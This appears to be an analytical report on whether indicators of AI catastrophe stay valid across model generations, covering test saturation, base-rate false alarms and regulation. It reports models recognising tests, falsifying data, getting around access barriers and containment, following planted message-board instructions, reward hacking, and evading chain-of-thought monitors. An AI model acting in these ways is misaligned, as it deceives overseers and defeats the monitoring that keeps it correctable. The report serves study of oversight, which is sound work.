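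Success at near-term forecasting is most relevant to the parts of a long-term forecast that near-term events can test. Suppose we accept the 2026 panel's risk estimates for 2100, 10% if AI progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow, and ignore anything in between. Someone who gives rapid progress a 10% chance then gets a total risk of 2.8%. If a few years of surprises raise that chance to 50%, the total becomes 6%. A good record of forecasting AI progress is a reason to trust a forecaster about this change, but the panel's two risk estimates remain untested.

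Forecasters who disagree about AI risk seem to disagree mostly about untested numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which 22 people worked together to find near-term questions whose answers would bring their views closer. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. The participants expected the answer to one of their best questions, due by 2030, to close only about 5% of the gap.

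## Why an indicator may stop working on the next generation of AI

Developers judge each new AI model with indicators they developed on older models. This is justified only if the indicators transfer, meaning they also work on the new model.

Statisticians distinguish a change in the inputs from a change in the relation between the indicator and the outcome. If only the inputs change, the new model gets different readings, but a given reading still corresponds to the same risk as before. That is no longer true if the relation changes.

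Suppose a monitor flags 2% of an older model's tasks. Serious incidents happen in one in 1,000 flagged tasks and in one in 100,000 of the others. The next model gets half as many flags. The table gives two possible explanations, per million tasks:

| | Older model | New model misbehaves half as often | Monitor misses half of the new model's misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged tasks | 20,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
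| Incidents in flagged tasks | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Incidents in other tasks | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| All incidents | 30 | 20 | 30 |

If the new model really misbehaves half as often, we can predict its incidents from the old rates:

P*(Y) = Σ P(Y | X = x) × P*(X = x)

Here X is the reading, Y is an incident, and the star marks the new model. The formula works only for readings that older models also had. If the monitor misses half of the misbehaviour, the formula still predicts 20 incidents, but 30 will happen. The flags are the same whether 20 or 30 incidents follow, so a developer would have to count incidents to tell which is true. There are no catastrophes to count, so we have to look for other signs that the relation between readings and incidents has changed.

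### Tests that become too easy

METR's best-known indicator is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. It fits a curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths and finds where the curve crosses 50%, so it needs some tasks that are too hard for the model.

By early 2026, METR was running out of tasks hard enough to test the newest models. Understanding AI reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, and that METR's confidence interval for the model's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, that interval covers about 15 months of progress. In May, METR added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The results had also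 become more sensitive to how METR analysed them. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier models.

Higher reliability is even harder to test. METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% time horizon would require about 300 very different tasks at each length. If even 2% of the tasks were broken, a perfect model would score 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

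METR has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones in an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

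A longer test may not measure the same thing as the old one. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks taking humans 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that future measures may stop using human hours. A threshold set in hours would then need a new justification.

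The relation between benchmark tasks and real work may be changing too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that its agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours on their own in October 2026, up from 23% in March. METR's benchmark horizons had already passed 16 hours in May. Part of this gap arises because METR measures task length by the time human testers take, and they don't know the project and are slower than its regular staff would be. But Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between real work and projections from METR's chart grew between June and October. If he is right, a benchmark threshold would now trigger too early, which is a safer error than triggering too late.

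Safety tests also saturate, meaning that models do so well on them that the scores can't show which model is safer. OpenAI dropped two of its tests for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or document to take over a model, because recent models did too well on them.

### Tests that the model recognises

A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will look safer as it gets better at recognising tests. If it misbehaves at rate m when it doesn't recognise a test and never when it does, and it recognises a share e of tests, testers will observe a rate of

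m × (1 − e)

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-6 Astra wrote about being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. If these figures were the true values of e, the observed rate would fall by 19% from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra without any improvement in behavior outside tests.

Some differences are probably too large for test recognition alone to explain. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 36 of 100, a rate 212 times as high. If recognition were the only cause of that difference, Astra must have recognised the test in at least 99.5% of runs. This is possible, since a model can recognise a test without writing that it has, but Apollo's figures don't show that it happened. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or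 against Astra's alignment, because the model was so often aware of being tested and the testing lasted only three days.

A test can also overstate the risk, because a model that thinks it is in a harmless simulation may be more careless than it would be in real use. OpenAI suggests treating a test in which a model reasons about its grader much like a test it has already seen in training.

### Training and selection

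Developers can weaken an indicator by training on it. Critics suspected this had happened when Astra stopped attacking OpenAI's honeypot. One precaution is to write the test after training has ended, as OpenAI did with a test of how models react to barriers such as an "access denied" error. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. But the same test will not be new when OpenAI trains its next model. Its researchers will already know which barriers Astra failed to respect and may train the next model to respect them.

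Choosing a model by its score on an indicator can distort the indicator, even without any training. Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model that all misbehave in 1% of runs, tests each in 1,000 runs, and releases the one with the fewest failures. Each version will fail ten times on average, but the best of the ten will typically fail only five or six times. The released version therefore looks almost twice as safe as the others purely by chance. Testing it again on new tasks would remove this advantage.

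The choice of test questions can have the same effect. Suppose two models each fail on 5% of prompts, and half of their failures are on the same prompts. If a developer builds a test from the older model's failures, the older model fails every question and the newer one fails half. The newer model appears twice as safe, although both fail equally often. OpenAI notes a related problem with its test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to overcome a model's refusals. Its attackers had developed the prompts against earlier models, so it expected those models to refuse less often than Astra. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that had not generated any training data. This addresses the effect of training but not the disadvantage to the older models.

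### Tools that open new routes

An indicator can also remain accurate for one kind of harm while models gain other ways to cause harm. After agents used a message board during the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI began developing tests of unintended communication between agents. In one test, an agent doing a browsing task finds a simulated message board with instructions to take actions such as disclosing private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none.

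OpenAI says none of these measurements covers agents working for the same user in the same coding tool, although it had noticed such agents communicating in internal tests. So it released Astra knowing that its new indicators did not cover this route. The UK AI Security Institute likewise built its test of attacks on open-source software only after models had attacked real projects.

An indicator can stop working even if the model doesn't change. Ziosi and colleagues point out that a frontier system's capabilities depend on its prompts, its tools and the other systems it interacts with, and that methods for anticipating misuse are immature. On 29 September, less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI added a section on "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model, to its system card. A failure rate measured in hour-long coding sessions may poorly predict how often an agent fails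 when it works all day, keeps its access to a user's accounts and has many more chances to act.

### Reasoning that reveals less

Many indicators of misbehaviour depend on reading a model's chain of thought. OpenAI checks how informative this reasoning is by having a second model read it and answer questions about what the first model did, such as whether it cheated on a coding task. Astra's reasoning was less informative than Sol's at most lengths.

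Most of the decline came from shorter reasoning, which often left out or weakened the evidence that the monitor needed. Astra also left its reasoning empty or nearly empty more often. When OpenAI compared reasoning of the same length, the gap between the two models largely closed in several tests but remained in others. For example, testers sometimes changed something that influenced Astra's answers to health questions, but its reasoning contained a different explanation that seemed independent of the change.

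Astra can also do more without writing any reasoning. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of the tasks it can complete this way, measured by how long they take a person, may have grown about tenfold. Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers instructed it to.

This could fully explain Astra's better record on internal coding tasks, where a monitor gave it 34 serious flags and Sol 73, only if the monitor caught a much smaller share of Astra's serious misbehaviour. If it caught 80% of Sol's, it would have to have caught only 37% of Astra's for the two models to have misbehaved equally often. The tests of informativeness used different tasks, so they can't show whether the monitor's performance fell that far. Monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol, although OpenAI attributes some of that improvement to flaws in the tests.

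OpenAI is still investigating the causes, but says it is fairly confident that it did not significantly reward or penalise the content of the reasoning directly. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, a design that passes information through the same layers repeatedly, so a model can do more of its thinking before it writes anything. Several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning. OpenAI accepts that if similar declines continue in future models, it would probably soon be much less confident that its current monitors can detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

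### When a causal finding carries over

Judea Pearl developed what Jackson and colleagues describe as a mathematical framework for predicting the effects of deliberate interventions. He and Elias Bareinboim later used it to work out when we can apply an experiment's result in a new setting. Their method starts with a causal diagram on which the researcher marks every quantity that may work differently in the new setting.

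If the marked differences can't affect the outcome of the intervention, the old result applies unchanged. If they affect it only through something we can measure, Z, we can adjust for them:

P*(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | do(X), Z = z) × P*(Z = z)

Here do(X) means that someone sets X deliberately, and Z is a characteristic that X doesn't affect. The formula requires that, once we know Z and have set X, the marked differences give us no further information about Y. For example, if a trial took place in Los Angeles, and New York differs only in having older residents, we can estimate the result for New York by weighting the trial's result for each age group by that group's share of New York's population.

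If a difference acts directly on the outcome, neither the old result nor an adjusted version is reliable, and we need outcome data from the new setting. OpenAI's tests in simulated workplaces contain a likely example. OpenAI ran its models with and without a policy that tells them when to ask the user for approval, and measured how often they did something harmful, such as making an unauthorised payment:

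| Model | Without the policy | With the policy | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% | 57% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% | 12% |

The policy had a similar effect on all three older models. Someone who expected it to reduce Astra's rate by about 60% would have predicted 1.4%, less than half the actual figure. This is probably because OpenAI had trained Astra to be careful without being told to, so the policy had less left to prevent. OpenAI could detect the difference because the harmful actions were common enough to count.

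Pearl and Bareinboim's conditions are useful even when we can't show that they hold, because applying them requires us to name the differences we are assuming don't matter. Two generations of AI models may differ in many ways, including their training data, training methods, size and tools, and any of these could affect how a model behaves when the stakes are high.

### Counting old evidence for less

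A developer who is unsure whether an old record applies to a new model can give it less weight. If older models ran for T years without a catastrophe and each of those years counts as w years for the new model, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of

3 / (wT)

If 1,000 failure-free years from earlier models count at full weight, the 95% upper confidence limit on the new model's failure rate is 0.3% a year. If those years count at one tenth, they are equivalent to 100 years and the limit rises to 3%. The new model would then need 900 failure-free years of its own to bring the limit back to 0.3%.

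The weight w is hard to choose. For failures common enough to count, a developer could check how well older models' rates predicted newer models' rates, but a weight that suits lies in chat may be wrong for break-ins. For some harms, the right weight is close to zero. Astra is the first model that OpenAI has rated as able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. If an attack requires that ability, the record of models that lacked it is no evidence of how often a model that has it will attack.

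Discounting matters more when releases are frequent. According to its log, METR added time horizons for five successive OpenAI models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and April 2026, or about one every two months. Each evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks. In May, it listed three recent models from different developers that it had not yet measured.

Outcome data accumulate far more slowly. The opening section's example, with a 10% or 20% yearly chance of an attack on critical infrastructure, needed about 466 system-years. If twelve developers each ran one system, that would take 39 years. Each developer, releasing a new model every two months, would go through more than 200 models in that time. If every model's record counted half as much as its successor's, the evidence would never add up to more than four system-years, because the old records would lose value as fast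 as new ones arrived.

The mismatch may be getting worse. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that AI progress at the company was, very roughly, twice as fast as in previous years. Outsiders can't check this well because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. If releases sped up to match, each model would be in use for half as long before its successor arrived.

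### Relations that may last

Some relationships have held across several generations of models. After METR replaced part of its task suite in January 2026, it found the same long-run doubling time for time horizons as before, 196 days (METR, 2026). OpenAI found that longer reasoning is still generally more informative than shorter reasoning, as it was in earlier models. These results are a reason not to discard an indicator whenever a new model appears. But a steady trend in time horizons shows only that the indicator behaves consistently, and the probability of a catastrophe at a given horizon could still change.

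Developers can also repeat their tests on every model. They can test the indicator itself, which is how OpenAI learned that Astra's reasoning had become less informative. Repeated tests can show that a monitor still detects misbehaviour, but not that the misbehaviour still predicts catastrophe.

Indicators may last longest when they are tied to physical or institutional steps that don't depend on which AI model someone uses. Cells grow at much the same speed whoever gives the advice, and a payment that requires two signatures still needs both if an agent prepared it instead of a person. These steps would be unmarked on Pearl and Bareinboim's diagram, so we could keep the old estimates for them and measure only the steps that AI has changed, as long as no hidden factor affects both kinds of step.

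An indicator that measures defenses at one step of an attack may stop working if attackers find a way around that step. For example, the share of DNA orders that companies screen could remain a good indicator of biological risk through many generations of AI models, but only while attackers have to order their DNA from a company.

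## False alarms when catastrophes are rare

Even an indicator that keeps working on new AI models may give mostly false alarms, because so few of the systems it checks are dangerous. Suppose a developer has a million deployments, and 100 of them will end in catastrophe unless someone intervenes. The developer's indicator is right about 99% of the dangerous deployments and 99% of the safe ones. It flags 99 dangerous deployments and 9,999 safe ones, so only about 1 flag in 100 is correct.

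### How often an alarm is right

Sensitivity is the share of dangerous cases that an indicator flags, and specificity is the share of safe cases that it leaves unflagged. Both are 99% in this example. Someone who receives an alarm wants to know something else, the positive predictive value, which is the probability that a flagged case is in fact dangerous. If D means that a case is dangerous and F that the indicator flags it, Bayes' theorem gives

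P(D | F) = P(F | D) × P(D) / P(F)

Flags come from both dangerous and safe cases, so P(F) is the sum of the two. With sensitivity s, specificity c and base rate b, the positive predictive value is

sb / [sb + (1 − c)(1 − b)]

If the base rate is 1 in 10,000 and an indicator has a 99% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate, the probability that an alarm is correct is 0.000099 / (0.000099 + 0.009999), or 0.98%. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, uses the same numbers for a medical test and admits that the answer surprised him too. People tend to ignore how rare the disease is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

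The next table keeps sensitivity at 99% and varies the other two numbers:

| Base rate | Specificity 99% | Specificity 99.9% | Specificity 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.98% | 9% | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0099% | 0.099% | 0.98% |

Better sensitivity would barely improve the positive predictive value. In the original example, catching every dangerous deployment would raise it only from 0.98% to 0.99%, whereas cutting false alarms to a tenth would raise it to 9%. For AI catastrophes, we don't know which row applies. A record with no catastrophes gives only an upper limit on the base rate, and therefore on the positive predictive value.

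### What a clean record leaves out

We can estimate an indicator's false-alarm rate even if no catastrophe has occurred. Suppose the indicator flagged 120 of 10,000 deployments and none of the 10,000 ended badly. The false-alarm rate is about 1.2%, with a 95% interval from 1.0% to 1.4%. A few flagged deployments may have been dangerous and ended well only by luck. But if only 1 in 10,000 deployments is dangerous, we would expect at most about one such case, which barely changes the estimate.

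The same record contains no information about the indicator's sensitivity, because no catastrophe occurred. With a base rate of 1 in 10,000 and a sensitivity of 99%, a flagged deployment would have a 0.82% chance of catastrophe. If the indicator had flagged its 120 deployments at random, each would have a 0.01% chance, the same as an unflagged deployment.

Researchers can plant dangerous cases and count how many the indicator finds. Axelsson describes a study of intrusion detection software that measured false alarms on normal computer activity, then inserted attacks to measure detection. But real attacks may differ from the planted ones. In a large evaluation for the US defence research agency DARPA, detection rates fell sharply for kinds of attack that were new to the detectors.

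OpenAI has only artificial cases for testing its coding-agent monitor at the highest severity level, so it can't estimate how many real cases the monitor would miss.

### Predicting suicide

Suicide is rare, but common enough for researchers to measure both false alarms and missed cases. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher et al., 2019) reviewed 64 models from studies with more than 14 million participants. Most models had an overall accuracy score of at least 0.80, but for most of them, the positive predictive value for death by suicide was 1% or less, meaning that at least 99 of every 100 warnings were false alarms.

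A model can concentrate risk well and still have a low positive predictive value when the outcome is rare, as *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits* illustrates. Among visits to mental health specialists, the 5% with the highest risk scores accounted for 48% of later suicide deaths, almost ten times their share. But only 0.26% of the patients with these scores died by suicide within 90 days. For suicide attempts, the top 5% of scores accounted for 43% of cases, and 5.4% of those patients made an attempt. The scores concentrated risk about equally well for both outcomes, but the positive predictive value was about 20 times as high for attempts because attempts are more common.

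Stricter cutoffs produce fewer false alarms but more misses. In *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors*, flagging the 1% of specialist visits with the highest predicted risk gave a positive predictive value of 11.1% for suicide attempts but caught only 18.2% of them. A simpler model had a positive predictive value of 10.4% and caught 16.0%, so the extra detail about each patient's history added little.

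Fanshawe and Fazel (2021), in *The ‘double whammy’ of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction*, cite a review that found all 35 studies it assessed were either at high risk of bias or not accurate enough. The review's accuracy targets were 80% sensitivity and 50% specificity. If 1% of patients die by suicide, a model that just met both targets would have a positive predictive value of only 1.6%.

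Some critics conclude that suicide prediction tools have no clinical value. Kessler, Bossarte and colleagues (2019), in *Suicide prediction models*, accept that existing tools are suboptimal but recommend ways to improve them. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) reports that the debate continues and that the number of models has grown substantially.

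### Computer intrusions and AI transcripts

Axelsson considered a small office network that logs a million records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so 2 in 100,000 records were part of an attack. Even a detector that caught every attack would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be true. If it caught 70% of attacks at that same false-alarm rate, 58% of its alarms would be true. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be true, even if the detector caught every attack.

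He then compared these requirements with published test results. Some detectors came close to meeting them, but others had false-alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times too high. He estimated that between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 of their alarms would be true. He acknowledged that his assumption about the number of intrusions was a guess, but on a network with far more attacks, the attacks themselves would be a more serious problem than false alarms.

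AI developers now search even larger records for rare events. In July 2026 Anthropic looked for hacking tests in which its models had reached the internet and broken into real systems. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. The report doesn't give the number of runs the search flagged, so we can't calculate the positive predictive value. With a specificity of 99%, the search would have flagged about 1,410 harmless runs.

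In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set that its first search had overlooked and identified a fourth incident in it, from January. The first search had therefore found three of the four known incidents, which suggests a sensitivity of 75%. But four incidents are compatible with a sensitivity anywhere from about 19% to 99%, and the estimate excludes any incidents that nobody has found. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic has since extended the search to 481 million transcripts without finding another.

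The clearest figures for false alarms come from a test of AI models as auditors of other models' work, described in OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*. The auditors caught about 98% of reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score by cheating. The article reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, so 40% of alarms were correct (the positive predictive value). If the odds that a given log contained cheating had been a thousand times lower, only about 1 alarm in 1,500 would have been correct.

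### When a doubtful alarm is worth acting on

Most people respond to a smoke alarm although it is usually only burnt toast, because checking the kitchen costs much less than a fire. Let p be the probability that an alarm is true, C the cost of responding, and L the loss that the response would avert if the alarm were true. Responding pays on average when pL is greater than C, or

p > C / L

With a positive predictive value of 0.98%, a response is justified if it costs less than about one hundredth of the loss it would avert when the alarm is true. For example, if a catastrophe would cost $10 billion and a response would halve its probability, the response to a true alarm averts an expected $5 billion, so the developer should be willing to spend up to $49 million on each alarm. That would certainly cover an engineer's time to read the logs, and might cover the cost of delaying a release.

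The calculation depends on the indicator's sensitivity, which nobody has measured. If the indicator predicts no better than chance, the same response is worth only $500,000.

An indicator is useful only if it can change the decision. In the example, a deployment without a flag has about a 1 in 990,000 chance of ending in catastrophe. If C/L is below that, the developer should take the precaution for every deployment and doesn't need the indicator. If C/L is above 1 in 102, the precaution isn't worth taking even after an alarm. The indicator helps with the many precautions with C/L between these values. But if the loss is human extinction, we may consider L so large that even precautions with a large C are worth taking without an alarm.

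A suicide risk tool can be worth using even if more than 99% of the patients it flags would not have died by suicide. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* describes a US primary care study that assumed a specificity of 95%. A safety plan with follow-up telephone calls was cost-effective if the positive predictive value was at least 0.07% for suicide deaths or 0.8% for attempts. For cognitive behavioural therapy, which costs more, the thresholds were 0.2% and 1.7%. The predictions for specialist visits had positive predictive values of 0.26% for deaths and 5.4% for attempts, which would pass all four thresholds, although primary care patients may differ.

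Some false alarms identify people who need help. *Development of an early-warning system for high-risk patients for suicide attempt* found that most false positives shared many strong risk factors with patients who did attempt suicide, and it recommended outreach to these false positives. An AI deployment that gives an agent too much access may likewise need fixing even if it would never have caused a catastrophe.

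### Checking the alarms

A developer can reduce false alarms by testing every flagged case again. The second test can be slow and expensive because it covers about 10,000 deployments instead of a million. Suppose it also has 99% sensitivity and specificity, and its errors are independent of the first test's. It would confirm about 98 of the 99 true alarms and 100 of the 9,999 false ones, raising the positive predictive value from 1% to 49.5%. However, the two tests together would catch about 98 of the 100 dangerous deployments, one fewer than the first test alone.

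Independence is doubtful if both tests react to the same thing. A monitor might flag legitimate security work because it looks like an attack, and another monitor reading the same transcript could easily make the same mistake. The table shows what happens if the follow-up test still confirms 98 true alarms but repeats more of the false ones:

| Share of false alarms the follow-up repeats | False alarms left | Positive predictive value |
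|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 100 | 49.5% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 8.9% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 1.9% |

The developer can measure this share by running both tests on ordinary, harmless deployments, but can't measure whether the tests would miss the same catastrophes. If the developer responds when either test raises an alarm, two independent tests with 99% sensitivity each would miss 1 in 10,000 dangerous cases. If they always miss the same cases, adding the second test leaves the miss rate at 1 in 100.

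Security staff can also wait for further signals before responding. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes this because responding to every signal is costly and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. Waiting is reasonable when an intruder does damage slowly, but risky if an agent could do irreversible harm before the next signal arrives.

A follow-up check must also be able to stop the response. In October 2025, an AI gun detector at a high school in Baltimore County mistook a student's bag of Doritos for a gun. Officials recognised the bag and cancelled the alert within about two minutes, but police came anyway. According to a lawsuit described in Bureau of AI's *Canceled AI Gun Alert Still Brought Armed Police*, at least six patrol cars arrived, some officers had their guns drawn, and police handcuffed and searched students.

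### When people stop listening

Repeated false alarms can make people ignore the true ones. Axelsson found no experiments on this with intrusion detectors, but studies of industrial control rooms suggested that most operators would stop trusting a device if half its alarms were false. He also mentions old advice that burglars should tackle an alarm system during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

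We should therefore consider how staff will respond to an indicator's alarms when we judge it. If staff investigate only a fifth of the alarms in the original example, chosen at random, they will catch about 20 of the 100 dangerous deployments. Suppose a stricter cutoff lowers sensitivity to 70% but raises specificity to 99.9%. There would be about 1,070 alarms instead of 10,098. If staff investigated them all, they would catch 70 dangerous deployments. The less sensitive indicator would then prevent more than three times as many catastrophes, as long as the investigations led to effective action.

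Developers can also use false alarms to improve an indicator. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher et al., 2022) argues that researchers should analyse false alarms as deeply as true ones. If half of the 9,999 false alarms came from routine password tests by security staff, excluding those tests would almost double the positive predictive value. But excluding them could also lower sensitivity, because an agent that learned to make an attack look like a password test would no longer set off the alarm.

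## What validation standards frontier AI indicators can meet

Governments have begun to require AI developers to assess catastrophic risks, and developers largely use indicators to do this. Two research groups have summarised the main rules, and neither summary includes a requirement to show that an indicator predicts harm.

### What laws and company policies require

The European Union's code of practice calls for developers of the most advanced models to model and estimate systemic risks, according to Jackson and colleagues. Developers can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria, as Stelling and colleagues explain. Risk modelling could produce evidence about an indicator, because the modeller has to connect the indicator to a harm. But the code doesn't define its "state of the art"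 standard, so it is unclear how good that evidence must be.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, including how they manage models used only inside the company. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could plausibly contribute to an event with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. The fines give developers a reason to keep their commitments vague, because it is easier to prove that a company failed a precise test than that its evaluation was not "appropriate".

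New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to report critical safety incidents. These reports may help validation more than another framework would, because researchers could count the incidents. Illinois's SB 315 concerns audits, and what an audit can show is limited by the claims auditors check.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, explains how the company's practices fit the Californian and European rules. It draws on standards that include ISO 42001. Ziosi and colleagues list ISO 42001 among the standards written mainly for narrow AI systems, so following it is weak evidence that a company's indicators work for frontier AI.

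OpenAI's main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That threshold is much higher than California's, so an indicator that worked for one definition might not work for the other. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets several criteria, one of which is being "measurable". The company tracked biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities, and said it had mature evaluations for them. Long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards were still research topics. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 involved hacking, which OpenAI tracked, but also agents that worked for days and got around their containment. In August, OpenAI said it was rewriting the policy, according to The Free Press Journal's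 *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54% overall, but only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, which covers indicators and thresholds. No developer scored above 10% on numerical targets for deployment safeguards, such as letting fewer than 1% of jailbreaks succeed. SaferAI, which did the scoring, also helped develop the criteria and write the framework that came third, but it published its reasoning so others could check it.

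Collman, Rogero and Brewer make a more fundamental criticism in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, part of a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They reviewed five frameworks and found none with a process for estimating the probability of catastrophe before and after safeguards. The frameworks also made no adequate allowance for tests that miss a dangerous ability, or for dangers nobody has thought of. The versions they reviewed date from March 2025 or earlier, and several companies have since replaced theirs. But Stelling and colleagues later found that no developer stated its risk tolerance as a probability combined with a severity.

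Collman and colleagues want developers to publish numbers even if they are guesses. Publishing them would show outsiders what a company believes and let them object, but it would not validate the indicators behind the guesses. The same is true of the critics' own view that an extinction-level disaster is very likely.

### Safety cases and capability thresholds

In a safety case, a developer gives its reasons and evidence for believing that a particular use of a system is acceptably safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that the developer must both show that a model is below the thresholds in its framework and justify those thresholds. Justifying the thresholds comes close to validating an indicator.

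Their illustrative safety case sets a limit of 1 in 10 million a year on the probability of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. By the rule of three, a record would have to cover 30 million system-years without such an event to show that a system meets this limit, so almost all of the support would have to come from other parts of the argument. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) still describes the debate about safety cases for frontier AI as "nascent".

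In September 2026 OpenAI proposed safeguards for reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes the company as treating safety cases as "an aspirational north star", which is weaker than requiring training to stop until a safety case is ready. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases, required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage, and demanded stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. Such evidence could show that a model behaves well in more situations, but someone would still have to show how that behaviour relates to the risk of catastrophe.

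By December OpenAI was proposing that all companies prove they have adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to pass a set level of capability. To define the levels, it favours perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. If a model gives probability pᵢ to each of the N tokens in a text, its perplexity is

exp[−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ]

Lower perplexity is better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

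OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies, partly because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give a passage a total probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. If one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 125, their perplexities are 10 and 6.3, although they predict the passage equally well. Perplexity also doesn't capture improvements that come from reasoning step by step. OpenAI's published values come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. A regulator could fix the tokenization problem by measuring probability per character of an agreed text, but would still need evidence that a given level is dangerous.

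### The argument that validation is unattainable

A sceptic could argue that nobody will ever validate an indicator of AI catastrophe:

1. To validate an indicator, we need outcomes to compare it with.
2. There have been no AI catastrophes.
3. Every substitute for outcomes rests on an assumption that only outcomes could test.
4. AI systems change before enough evidence accumulates.

Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody can show a risk model is valid without checking it against the outcomes it is meant to help prevent.

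Only some kinds of validation require observing the outcome an indicator is meant to predict. Researchers can check a deception monitor against labelled conversations, or test whether AI helps novices in a laboratory, without a catastrophe occurring. This evidence is weaker than observed outcomes would be, but it still has some value. A developer who calls an indicator of catastrophe "validated" seems to be claiming more than accurate measurement, which is a good reason to specify what claim has been validated.

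Whether any outcomes have occurred depends on how severe an outcome must be to count. The 2026 forecasting panel's median expert gave roughly a 16% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2031. Smaller harms are already happening. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. These may not be 100 independent incidents, since one swarm of agents can affect many organisations, but they could provide far more data than the two episodes OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute had described in detail. The sceptic is right that the largest catastrophes have not occurred.

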